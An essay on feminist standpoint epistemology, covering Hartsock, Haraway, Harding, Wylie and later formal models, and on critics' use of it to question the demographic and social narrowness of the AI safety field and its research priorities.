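# Standpoint epistemology and the critique of "neutral" reasoning in AI safety

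## What does standpoint theory claim?

Standpoint epistemology, or standpoint theory, is a feminist theory of knowledge. Its proponents hold that social position shapes what people can know, and that critical work that starts from the lives of marginalised people can correct errors that dominant groups do not notice. Critics of AI research use the theory, or similar arguments, against the people who worry most about advanced AI, whom they describe as a socially narrow group that mistakes its own outlook for a neutral one.

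The dispute involves two research fields and two communities. AI safety is a research and policy field concerned mainly with advanced AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend (misalignment), that people misuse, or that nobody can control. AI ethics focuses mainly on discrimination, exploitation and other social harms of AI systems in use. Rationalists are members of an online community around the website LessWrong who try to improve their reasoning and who were early to raise concerns about advanced AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and many of them consider AI safety work one of those ways.

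Both sides often confuse standpoint theory with the simpler view that members of an oppressed group are right because of who they are. The theory's founding texts make more careful claims, and some passages openly reject the simpler view.

### The argument from labour

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the theory to Hegel's account of master and slave, from which later readers took the idea that the slave is better placed than the master to understand oppression. Marx and Engels applied the idea to the factory, and the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács gave it its sharpest form. Lukács thought that a bourgeois man can go on imagining that he directs his own life, but that a worker's daily experience shows him this is an illusion. *The self undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), a critical post on the blog Love of All Wisdom, quotes Lukács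 calling this awareness a matter of life and death for the working class and warning against transferring the argument to any other group.

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock (1983), in *The Feminist Standpoint*, a chapter of the collection *Discovering Reality*, transferred it anyway. Her model is Marx's analysis of the hiring of a worker. In the market, the hiring looks like a contract between two free and equal people exchanging things of equivalent value. In the workplace, in Marx's account, the employer gives the orders, the worker produces more value than the wage pays for, and the employer keeps the difference, which Marx calls surplus value. A person who only buys and sells has no occasion to see what happens in the workplace.

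Hartsock extends Marx's story of the factory worker to the home. There, the man who was timid in the factory walks in front, followed by a woman whom Marx left out, carrying the groceries and the baby. Like the factory worker, she deals all day with materials and bodily needs, but her contact with them does not stop at the end of a shift, and more of her work goes into things the household uses rather than sells. Raising children also requires her to help another person develop while gradually giving up control, which factory work does not involve.

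A man at the top of this arrangement lives by exchange, while other people cook his meals and raise his children. Hartsock expects his view of society to be partial because it leaves out the work he depends on. She also calls it "perverse", meaning that it reverses the real order of importance. People make goods in order to live, but in the market a thing's use looks less important than its price. She finds the same reversal in the long philosophical habit of ranking mind above body and the abstract above the concrete. She draws on object relations theory, a school of psychoanalysis, to explain how individual men and women come to think in these ways. She argues that boys form a self by separating from their mothers, while girls keep a sense of continuity with theirs. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, the philosopher of science Alison Wylie (2003) reports that this psychoanalytic explanation has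 drawn the sharpest criticism, and she thinks the argument from labour stands without it.

For Hartsock, a standpoint is a critical understanding of society that a group achieves by working through its own position in it. Occupying that position is not enough, because the ruling view is partly true of the society it has helped to make, and oppressed people take part in that society too. People with power arrange society to fit their view of it, so workers really do sell their labour, and women must live within relations that men have shaped. Seeing past the ruling view requires analysis and the education that people get from trying to change their circumstances. Hartsock gives the example of housework, where feminists had to fight even to have unpaid care count as work and not simply as love. She calls the standpoint "feminist" rather than "female" because it has to be achieved.

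Hartsock was describing institutions and said she did not mean to attribute either outlook to individual women or men. She also set aside differences of race and class among women, with some reluctance because this could hide the experience of lesbians and women of colour. By 1998 she preferred to speak of "standpoints" in the plural and regretted having made no theoretical room for those differences. Love of All Wisdom objects that the plural version loses the material argument that made the original plausible.

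### Objectivity without a view from nowhere

Donna Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, argued against the conclusion that if everybody sees society from somewhere, nobody can be objective about it. She had watched feminist critics of science, herself included, go back and forth between two positions. The first treated scientific claims as moves in a struggle for power, which left feminists with little to say about the real world. The second was a feminist version of objectivity, a word they had good reasons to distrust.

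Haraway's essay criticises the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from no particular place. She argues against it using examples of eyes and cameras. Dogs see few colours and live largely by smell, insects have compound eyes, and the colour photographs of Jupiter that people put on coffee tables began as digital signals from a space probe, which technicians turned into pictures. Each of these is an active and specific way of seeing rather than a direct view of the world. Someone who understands how the instrument works can still say what it registers and answer for the result. Haraway calls this situated knowledge, meaning knowledge shaped and limited by the knower's social and bodily position. She thinks it is the only kind that can be objective, because no one can be held to account for a claim made from nowhere.

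Relativism fails for the same reason. A relativist who says all positions are equal also doesn't say where she stands or what her position might hide. Haraway therefore calls relativism the mirror image of the claim to a universal view, and counts both as "god tricks".

Haraway prefers the viewpoints of subjugated people, on fairly modest grounds. They know from experience how powerful people deny or forget things while claiming to see comprehensively, so they have "a decent chance" of noticing when this happens. But their viewpoints are not "innocent". They need the same critical examination as any other, and academics may romanticise or appropriate them while claiming to see from below. Haraway also argues that nobody can simply "be" a woman or a colonised person and thereby see critically from that position, because people do not fully understand even themselves. Anyone who cites her essay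 in support of the authority of identity is therefore misreading it.

Haraway gives little guidance on what a researcher should do. The philosopher Sandra Harding comes closer to a procedure in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993). Feminist researchers had recently found sexist assumptions in a great deal of respected work in biology and the social sciences, and Harding asks how people with an avowed political purpose had produced less distorted results than colleagues who aimed at neutrality. Many of the researchers answered that the earlier work was careless and that they had applied the ordinary methods more rigorously. Harding thinks this is only part of the explanation, because careful use of those methods would still have missed some of the errors.

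Harding's reason is that checks can fail to detect an assumption when all the checkers share it. When several teams repeat an experiment and one investigator's values have biased the result, teams with other values will tend to get a different result, which draws attention to the bias. If all the teams share the assumption behind the bias, their results will agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation. In statistical terms, repetition averages out errors that vary between observers but does not remove an error they have in common. Peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before publication, has the same limit when all the reviewers share the author's assumption. Harding finds it implausible that, in a society stratified by sex and race, a scientific community without women or African Americans would discover the sexist and racist assumptions that benefit its own members.

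Some assumptions also enter before any testing begins. Conventional accounts of scientific method cover how to test hypotheses but include little about the earlier stage, when somebody decides what the problem is, defines the main concepts and chooses which hypotheses to test. A mistaken assumption made at this stage becomes part of the question before anyone collects data, and even the best test of the wrong hypotheses will not remove it.

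Harding regards the objectivity of value-free method as weak because it catches the values on which scientists differ but misses the ones they share. It also directs scientists to eliminate all social values, although in her view some, especially democratic ones, have tended to make research less distorted. She wants a stricter standard, whereas some other feminists wanted to give up on objectivity. Her standard, which she calls strong objectivity, requires researchers to examine their own assumptions and social position as critically as they examine their evidence. In *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) goes further and separates objectivity from neutrality. She calls neutrality an obstacle when distorting interests have shaped a project from the outset, presumably because a researcher who doesn't take sides leaves those interests in place.

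Researchers cannot examine an assumption they do not notice, so they need a position from which they can notice it. Harding therefore advises them to start from marginalised lives when choosing questions. These lives supply problems and research agendas, "not the solutions". The answers may lie in the conduct of people at the centre, who make the policies under which others live.

She takes her main example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. It starts with what many women do all day, which is to look after the bodies of children, men, the sick and the old, and to clean the places where those bodies live and work. Asking what this work makes possible for other people shows that it frees men in the ruling groups to do abstract work such as management and administration. These men have not noticed the connection because the better the women do the work, the less it looks like work, until it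 seems to be part of nature. The same oversight appears in theories. Sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by evolution, describe altruism as natural in females, and many Marxists write about the labour of the working class without asking who does the housework.

An investigator can now ask questions that the older frameworks had no place for, such as why this work falls mainly to women, and what follows for the economy, the state, the family and the schools when one group does the bodily and emotional work and another does the "head" work. Answering them takes ordinary research, much of it on men and on institutions. The example is good evidence that changing the starting point can reveal new questions. Harding makes the stronger claim that these questions lead to a less partial and distorted understanding of women's lives, men's lives and the causal relations between them than questions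 that come only from the abstract work of the ruling men. The example alone does not establish this, because it does not compare the rival answers. She calls the starting point necessary but not sufficient for maximising objectivity.

The investigator does not have to be a woman. Harding observes that Hegel was not a slave and that Marx, Engels and Lukács did not do the kind of labour from which they started their theories. But she expects much of people from dominant groups who want to do the same, including careful listening, knowledge of the other group's history, and an honest look at how they contribute to its disadvantage. Like Haraway, she is not a relativist. Some old theories implied that a woman's uterus wanders around her body when she takes a mathematics course, and Harding does not think this claim is as true as its denial.

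### Three theses

Standpoint theorists disagree about many things, including whether they have a single theory at all. The restatement by Wylie and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry nevertheless yield three theses, and it is worth keeping them apart, because a reader can accept one and doubt the next. (The encyclopedia's own list differs slightly. Its third item is a rule of method, to begin research on power from marginalised lives, and achievement comes in with the definition of a standpoint.)

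According to the situated knowledge thesis, social location systematically shapes and limits what people know. Wylie understands location structurally, as the material conditions people live in, the work they do and for whom, and the concepts they have for interpreting all of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the thesis with an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot: one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another, who uses a wheelchair, sees stairs and no ramp. The thesis applies to everyone, and it does not by itself imply that some people know better than others.

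The achievement thesis adds that a standpoint has to be earned by collective critical work and does not come with membership of a group. Anyone can have a perspective just by occupying a social position. Wylie accepts the distinction but thinks theorists should also study the effects of location alone, and she cites a case from archaeology, her own field. In the late 1980s archaeologists, most of them women, began to ask about women and gender in past societies. Nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism, so they can hardly count as having a feminist standpoint. They still challenged sexist assumptions in virtually every active area of archaeology. Wylie suggests that their presence in the field partly explains this. They belonged to the first generations in which women made up more than a fifth of archaeologists,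 and the mismatch between their careers and the discipline's ideas about gender roles made some of them alert to questions their predecessors had not asked.

The third and most contested claim is the epistemic advantage thesis, which Wylie calls the inversion thesis. It holds that marginalised people may know some things better than privileged people do. Her fullest illustration comes from Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, in which a Black domestic worker solves a murder in the rich white family that employs her. The family talk in front of Blanche as if she were not there. She clears away their rubbish, runs their errands, and checks what she learns with a network of people who know the family's history. To make a living, she has had to learn to judge employers' characters quickly, and she has no stake in the family's own version of events. Although a detective story cannot show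 how often such advantages occur in life, this one shows that they would consist of better access to evidence, practice in interpreting it, and less reason to ignore it.

Wylie also limits the advantage. Workers in a Mexican export factory will know in detail how managers get the most out of them. But they may lack the information and training to explain why the factory came to their district from West Virginia, or why it may leave for Indonesia, since restricted access to education is often part of being oppressed. "Better" refers only to familiar virtues such as fit with the evidence, internal coherence, consistency with well-established knowledge and explanatory power. No inquiry can maximise all of these at once, so any advantage holds for a particular inquiry and purpose. In *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, her presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical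 Association, Wylie (2012) again says only that the marginalised "may, in fact" be better knowers.

According to Wylie, advocates and critics agree that a viable version of the theory must avoid two assumptions. The first is that women, or the members of any other group, share an essence that gives them a common way of knowing. The second is that people automatically know more, or know better, because of their social position. She doubts that anyone who defended standpoint theory as a theory of knowledge ever held either view, though she concedes that if there is essentialism in the early work, it is in Hartsock's use of psychoanalysis. Wylie thinks people have to investigate case by case whether gender, or any other feature of social position, makes a difference to a given inquiry. None of the three theses therefore entails deference, the practice of adopting another person's judgement as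 one's own because of who that person is.

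## Does a marginalised position give better knowledge?

Oppression often deprives people of schooling, money and time, all of which help in finding things out. Anyone who claims that it can also give them more knowledge has to explain how, and standpoint theorists have proposed several mechanisms. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, by the philosopher Briana Toole (2023), starts from an example in which two friends of equal skill work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals. Neither has reason to trust herself over the other, unless one of them has drunk too much wine or has guessed without looking at the bill. Toole therefore defines a person as having an epistemic advantage on a question if she has more of the relevant evidence or reasons from it more competently.

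Marginalised people get some extra evidence because they are present when others mistreat them. Emily Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that a woman who steps outside her expected role faces the penalties that maintain it, which gives her evidence that the role is social and not natural. Society presses men into roles too, but Tilton thinks people notice the pressure more when the role is demeaning. Once people have compared such experiences, they can name them, and the names help them notice more. Toole's example is colourism, the preference for lighter skin. A reader who has this concept can see that magazines put light-skinned Black actresses on their covers more often than dark-skinned ones, a pattern other readers may miss.

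People who are worse off under a social order also have less motive to excuse it, and they know from their own lives that the stereotypes used to justify it are false. Like Blanche in Neely's novel, they have to understand the people with power over them, who can mostly ignore the perspective of people with less power.

These are reasons to expect a tendency, but there are also tendencies in the other direction. Toole accepts the philosopher Lidal Dror's observation that oppressed people may believe the ideology that justifies their treatment, or have their own motives for not looking at it closely. She still expects them, on the whole, to have more evidence than other people about oppression and how it works, and stronger motives to examine it.

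### A model of who listens to whom

The philosopher Jingyi Wu studied this question with computer simulations. As Wu explains in *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, it is hard to measure who has better knowledge, and harder still to show which of many causes is responsible. The simulations in *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin* (2022) isolate one feature of marginalisation: dominant groups often ignore what marginalised people tell them, while marginalised people have to listen to dominant groups. As an example, Wu cites Meera Deo's study of American law schools, in which one professor had counted more than ten occasions when colleagues ignored her suggestion and then welcomed it from a man.

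Suppose that some doctors have two drugs. Drug A is familiar and works half the time. Drug B is new, and the doctors know only that its success rate is either a little above one half (0.5 + ε) or a little below (0.5 − ε). In fact B is the better drug. Each doctor begins with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that this is so. In every round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 prescribe B and the rest prescribe A. They then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence, using their own results and those of the colleagues they listen to. If ε is 0.1, a doctor who starts at 0.7 and sees B succeed once moves to

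(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78.

Doctors learn nothing about B from the results of A, because A works half the time whether B is better or worse. A doctor who wrongly gives up on B, and hears only from others who have also given up on it, will therefore never discover the mistake.

Wu's two groups of agents differ only in that dominant agents update on their own group's results, while marginalised agents update on everyone's. She used communities of 3, 6, 12 and 18 agents, with the marginalised group making up a sixth, a third, a half or two-thirds of the total. B's success rate ranged from 0.51 to 0.8, and each agent made between 1 and 20 trials per round. She ran the simulation 10,000 times at each setting, and did the same for a comparison community in which everyone updates on everyone's results.

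A run can end with all agents almost certain (above 0.99) that B is better, or with all of them at 0.5 or below and nobody testing B. It can also end with the marginalised agents right and the dominant agents wrong. The reverse cannot last, because the marginalised agents would keep hearing about the dominant group's successes with B.

At every setting, the marginalised group reached the truth more often than the dominant group. It also got there faster and chose B more often along the way. The set-up meant that any difference in accuracy could only favour the marginalised group, because whenever the two groups settle on different beliefs, the marginalised group is the one that is right. The simulation shows that such splits do occur. The marginalised group is faster because its members learn from more results. In a community of 18 that is one-third marginalised, each marginalised agent learns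 from 18 people's results and each dominant agent from only 12.

More surprisingly, marginalised agents reach the truth more often than members of the community in which everyone listens, even though both receive the same amount of information per round. The exception is problems so easy that learning takes about three rounds or fewer. The difference arises when early tests of B happen to go badly. A community that pools all its results will then abandon B together. Dominant agents hear fewer results and take longer to give up, so some are still testing B, and marginalised agents who had abandoned it can see the later successes and return to it. This is a version of an effect the philosopher Kevin Zollman found earlier, in which groups with fewer connections learn more slowly but more reliably.

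The community as a whole reaches the truth less often and more slowly than one in which everyone listens, because it succeeds only if the dominant group does, and that group is in effect a smaller community working alone.

Wu also varied the assumptions. In one version, agents are more likely to form a link with a member of their own group than with an outsider, so marginalised agents may have no more sources than dominant ones when they are the minority. They still reach the truth more often, but generally take longer. In another version, dominant agents discount marginalised agents' results but do not ignore them. Lasting splits then disappear and the two groups are right equally often, although the marginalised group still learns faster. Its advantage in final accuracy therefore depends on the dominant group ignoring its results completely.

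Wu calls her result "one possible explanation" of the epistemic advantage thesis. She has found a condition sufficient to produce an advantage, but does not claim it is the usual cause or the one Hartsock had in mind. All her agents face the same problem, so the model leaves out the distinctive experience that most standpoint theorists rely on. It also assumes that marginalised people can see the dominant group's results. In a commentary published with Wu's summary, Zollman points out that this assumption fails where a group has no access to education.

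The advantage comes from a position in the network, which people who are not oppressed can also occupy. Wu's example is company scientists who read academic research but withhold their own findings. Similarly, if a dominant group uses what marginalised people report but hides its own evidence, the dominant group has the advantage in the model.

### Partial views and shared natures

If every view of society is partial, as the situated knowledge thesis implies, it is hard to say why one would be better than another. An observer with no position of her own could rank them, but standpoint theorists deny that such an observer exists. Philosophers call this problem the bias paradox.

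On Toole's account, people often compare partial views without having a complete one. A doctor and a patient read the same medical file, which records anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face. The patient suspects panic attacks and the doctor infers high blood pressure. The doctor's view is also partial, but training has given her more concepts and more practice in applying them. Toole argues that marginalised standpoints are richer in a similar way, because the people who hold them have learned the commonly used concepts and added others to describe their own experience.

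This answers the paradox logically by showing that one partial view can be better than another, but it does not show that marginalised standpoints are in fact richer. People excluded from universities will lack some of the concepts used there. Toole holds that people who have achieved a standpoint reason without the distortions of ideology, but she leaves open how to identify them, and Tilton admits that it is difficult to judge whether anyone has achieved one. If the test were agreement with a feminist analysis of society, it would be circular to use the standpoint as evidence for that analysis. Standpoints therefore have to be compared by ordinary criteria such as Wylie's, which include fit with the evidence and explanatory power.

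The philosophers Susan Hekman and Susan Haack raise a separate objection, that a group can have an advantage only if all its members, and nobody else, share some feature that explains it. Tilton and Toole reply in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, much as Wylie does, that most standpoint theorists never proposed a biological feature of this kind. But many did appeal to a shared experience of subordination, which is harder to defend than it looks because race and class change what it is like to be a woman. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins responded by describing a standpoint of Black women. Black women also differ in class, sexuality and disability, however, so the group could be subdivided until each person has her own standpoint.

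Tilton and Toole answer with the achievement thesis. If people reach a standpoint by comparing their lives and working out what keeps them at a disadvantage, they do not need to have had the same experiences, and their differences become further evidence. The mechanisms behind the advantage do not require a shared nature either. They imply only that, on average, women will have more evidence about sexism than men, much as people who live beside a factory will know more about its smell. These averages are a weak guide to what any one person knows.

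### Who can earn a standpoint?

The achievement thesis creates its own difficulty. If anyone who does the critical work can earn a standpoint, social position no longer seems to matter, although its importance made the theory distinctive. If only members of the marginalised group can earn one, everyone else apparently has to take their word for what it reveals.

Some theorists have accepted that only members of a marginalised group can have the advantage. Sharon Crasnow, for example, wrote that marginalisation is necessary but not sufficient for it. Tilton argues that if a standpoint also reveals important truths that people cannot reach in any other way, then dominant groups can never understand the oppression of others, however hard they try. Tilton calls this the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis and rejects it with a historical example. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller, a white feminist,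 published an influential book on rape that drew on the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Tilton thinks Brownmiller's race helps to explain the mistake but did not make it inevitable. Three years earlier another white woman, Gerda Lerner, had criticised the same myth and described the harm it did to Black women. One such case is enough to refute a claim about what people *cannot* know. It also fits the more modest view that marginalised people tend to notice such things first, since Lerner credited Black women with seeing the connection between the myth and the harm clearly and early.

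Tilton still gives social position a role. Marginalised life supplies the evidence and incentive that a group needs to produce a standpoint, which outsiders can then learn with more effort. Toole compares the process to professional training. In consciousness-raising, people meet, compare their experiences and look for common causes, and Toole thinks this work is both necessary and sufficient for a standpoint, whoever does it. Both accounts avoid the dilemma, but they limit the advantage of a marginalised position, because outsiders who have learned what a standpoint reveals share most of its benefit. Position is then a better guide to who will discover something than to who is right in a later argument between informed people.

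Toole concedes that outsiders may never have the experience of oppression itself, but she thinks they can get evidence of it from what others tell them and what they observe.

The disagreement has practical consequences, because people who believe they cannot understand something have good reason to defer. Tilton and Toole distinguish this from deferring to climate scientists, whose evidence a person could in principle study but lacks the time to. They discuss a case from philosophers who defend deference, in which a non-binary person says that putting mermaids and aliens on the signs for gender-neutral toilets is harmful. The defenders think a listener who is not non-binary should accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons. Tilton and Toole object that the listener will then be unable to explain the judgement to anyone else or recognise a similar harm elsewhere. Habitual deference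 also leaves all the work of understanding to people who are already burdened. They note a further problem, raised by Dror and others, that it is difficult to hold people responsible for ignorance they could never have escaped. Tilton and Toole instead propose giving marginalised people's testimony special weight on relevant subjects, which means asking why the speaker believes it and following up the answer.

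The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts standpoint epistemology but objects to deference. In the abstract of a talk, *Being-in-the-Room* (2020), he calls the theory's claims "entirely unobjectionable" and attributes the controversy to the way people apply them. His essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* opens with a journalist who offers him her story because she has no idea what it is like to be Black. Táíwò worries about who receives such offers. According to the notice for his Cooper Union lecture, *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022), the people most affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, short of work, or among the 44% of the world's population without internet access. A member of an oppressed group who has reached a university seminar or a newspaper's list of contacts is therefore unrepresentative of that group, and deferring to that person may tell the listener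 little about the others.

Jessica Flanigan (2022), in *Credibility and the Standpoint Expectation*, doubts that listeners should ever consider a speaker more credible because of the speaker's social position. She grants that experience of oppression can be an important source of knowledge, but knows of no general evidence that oppression itself makes people better at forming accurate beliefs. People who understand what an injustice is like may not know best what to do about it, and if audiences reward a certain background, speakers have a reason to misrepresent theirs. Flanigan also mentions that judges often excuse victims of violence from juries in assault and murder trials. This is weaker support, because judges' worries about victims don't establish how accurately the victims would have judged.

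Social position still has a modest use under her argument. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a 2024 Cardiff University blog post, recommends seeking out evidence from oppressed people without deferring to them completely. It suggests that social position can be a proxy for things a listener cannot observe, such as a speaker's experience. Position adds little when the listener can examine the speaker's evidence.

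### Variety without advantage

Many arguments for including marginalised people in research need only the claim that people from different backgrounds tend to make different mistakes, which is weaker than the epistemic advantage thesis. A group whose members have different biases is less likely to agree on an error, and together its members know more facts and notice more assumptions than any one of them. Harding's argument about research teams that all share an assumption is largely of this kind. It does not assume that any member has a better view than the others, since a newcomer's view can be as partial as everyone else's and still be useful if it is partial in a different way.

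The epistemic advantage thesis and the argument from variety support different decisions. Suppose a university department is choosing between two applicants, one of whom is marginalised. A committee member who relies on the epistemic advantage thesis would favour the marginalised applicant as probably the better researcher, and a colleague could reply that the committee should test both applicants' ability directly. That reply does not work against the argument from variety, because an applicant can add something the department lacks without being the stronger researcher individually. But the argument from variety applies only while a group is under-represented, and it favours any missing outlook, including those of people who are not oppressed.

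Variety can also arise without injustice. In another of Wu's models, agents search for solutions to a complex problem by looking at what others have found. Groups whose members choose at random among the solutions better than their own eventually do better than groups whose members always copy the best one, because random choice keeps more approaches in use.

### Which subjects does the advantage cover?

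Tilton declines to list the subjects on which marginalised people know better, and agrees with Wylie that only investigation can settle the matter. Still, the proposed mechanisms make an advantage most likely on questions about how discrimination works, how institutions treat the people under them, and how a rule or design affects people its makers did not have in mind, as when a wheelchair user notices a missing ramp.

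The thesis is much harder to defend for technical forecasts about AI, such as when AI systems will be able to do a certain job or whether a training method will produce a system that conceals its aims. Living with discrimination provides little evidence about either question. An advantage in motive might still apply, since someone whose salary does not depend on an AI company has less reason to believe what suits the company, but many well-off outsiders are independent in the same way. Wu's mechanism may even favour insiders here, because a company's researchers can read the public literature while keeping their own results private. Establishing an advantage on such questions would require comparing the track records of forecasters from different social positions who had similar training and information. Toole, Tilton and Wu offer no such comparison.

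Few forecasts about AI are purely technical. An estimate of the harm a system will do includes assumptions about who will use it, on whom, and whether those people will be able to object, and marginalised people may well have evidence on these points that engineers lack. Forecasters also have to decide which outcomes are worth forecasting, and if they all come from similar backgrounds, they may leave out the same ones. Making their predictions more accurate would not reveal the omission.

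## Does it matter who works on AI safety?

Critics of AI safety often argue that the field recruits from a narrow part of society, and that narrow groups overlook harms they do not suffer themselves. They conclude that the field ranks the dangers of AI wrongly, placing human extinction too high and discrimination too low.

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made an early version of this argument in her June 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She called the worry about machines smarter than humans a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into systems that categorise people. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, who perhaps had most to fear from an "apex predator", but that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias.

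*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives a fuller version of this critique when describing, without endorsing, the stereotypes that the AI ethics and AI safety communities hold of each other. In this version, safety researchers are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds who believe their priorities serve humanity impartially. Some critics add that elites worry about AI harming everyone because they have little to fear from it otherwise.

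The argument resembles Sandra Harding's point that a research community will miss an assumption all its members share, but the critics mostly support it in other ways. Crawford's passage relies only on differences in what people have to fear. Cremer and Kemp, who research human extinction and global catastrophe, criticise their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They draw on studies of how diverse groups solve problems and on the case for democracy. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he represented all human beings. They do not cite Hartsock, Haraway or Sandra Harding. None of these arguments depends on the epistemic advantage thesis, because the weaker argument from variety is enough.

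### How narrow is the field?

Cremer and Kemp describe existential risk research as homogeneous, to varying degrees, in income, class, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality and religion. They add that analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels and that most of it happens in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. The demographic figures they cite, however, come from a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were male. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve on human biology, and their ideas influenced the field, but an old survey of them is poor evidence about who works on AI safety now.

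*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites studies showing that white and Asian, English-speaking men dominate AI research as a whole. They are probably over-represented in AI safety too. This pattern is also a problem for the critics, because a feature that safety researchers share with most other AI researchers cannot by itself explain why safety researchers worry more about extinction.

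There is better evidence that the field is narrow in its funding, location and social ties. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a network of non-profits and training programmes that depends on a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which Transformer discloses. Researchers cluster in London and the Bay Area, where some of them live with and date one another, and many publish on LessWrong before, or instead of, publishing in a journal. An independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his team told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than assessing a stranger. Hiring this way tends to reproduce the existing group even if nobody means to exclude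 anyone.

Silva and Oduro draw on a similar account by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who in 2023 described AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning people joined by shared commitments, methods and funding. Some of this isolation was involuntary. Most academics regarded work on AI alignment as fringe until quite recently, so the people who took it seriously had to find each other and build their own institutions. Interest has since spread, and applications to MATS, one of the main training programmes, have risen about twentyfold in three years, so older descriptions of the field may be out of date.

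An insular group can mislead itself whatever its demographics. Transformer quotes researchers who examined papers on "scheming", meaning an AI system's pursuit of hidden aims. They found that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expected very powerful AI soon. They feared that these authors would read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as ape-language researchers did fifty years ago. Recruiting more women from the same circle of friends would not remove this bias, but recruiting a sceptic from another discipline might, even if he were a white man.

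Researchers may also withhold criticism for fear of losing funding. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about the reception of her paper with Kemp, Cremer reports that senior scholars privately warned them that criticising central figures could cost them funding. She also found that the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. This is one author's account of about twenty reviewers. Several funders replied that they would not penalise such criticism, and some offered to pay for more of it. One commenter blamed the hostility on the paper, saying it often asserted its case without arguing it. But researchers who believe criticism is dangerous will keep quiet even if the funders are sincere.

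### What do safety papers leave out?

If narrow groups overlook harms they do not suffer, their publications should neglect those harms. Silva and Oduro looked for this pattern in 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. In a second pass, it discarded papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

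Safety papers grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers at 6.0%. The two classes differ sharply in the harms they mention and the evidence they use:

| Share of papers, 2020–2025 | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
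| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only 8 of the safety papers mention race, and 6 of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. None names Black or African-diaspora communities.

Part of these contrasts comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro counted discrimination as a subject of ethics, and took their definition of safety from the policies of leading AI companies, which concentrate on misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Each paper could have only one class, so a paper on racial bias in a language model went into ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Under the coding rule for harm, a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could fall outside the 11%. The figure measures attention to social harms, and is weak evidence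 of whether safety researchers care what happens to people.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their finding about race is "partly true by construction" and offer three checks that they consider independent of the labels. One of these, the count of safety papers that mention race, does depend on the labels, because the sorting had already placed most work on racial bias outside safety. The other two are stronger. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish just 2.5% of the papers in the study. Several of these papers find that measures meant to make AI safer, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, but still present the problem as one of ethics.

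The study may also miss much of the community that the critics have in mind. It leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, and titles and abstracts do not cover everything an author discusses later in a paper. Of the safety papers it includes, 72% are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Just 28 papers deal mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or the control of models that may be untrustworthy. The sample therefore does not show that researchers are studying extinction instead of racism.

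A different definition of safety would change the result again. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI. They argue that this view conflicts with how people in the field talk about AI safety. But if the field adopted it, most of the ethics papers would count as safety papers, and much of the gap would disappear without any change in the research itself.

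A safety researcher could reply that this is a division of labour, in which some researchers study discrimination and others study loss of control. That is a fair defence of any single paper, but a weaker defence of the whole arrangement if only one field's findings determine when a company has to act. Most leading developers have published frameworks that specify which dangerous capabilities would oblige them to add safeguards. Silva and Oduro report that few of these frameworks include a comparable trigger for discrimination, and they name NVIDIA and Cohere as the exceptions. The rarity of such triggers is better evidence of a practical imbalance than the number of papers on each subject.

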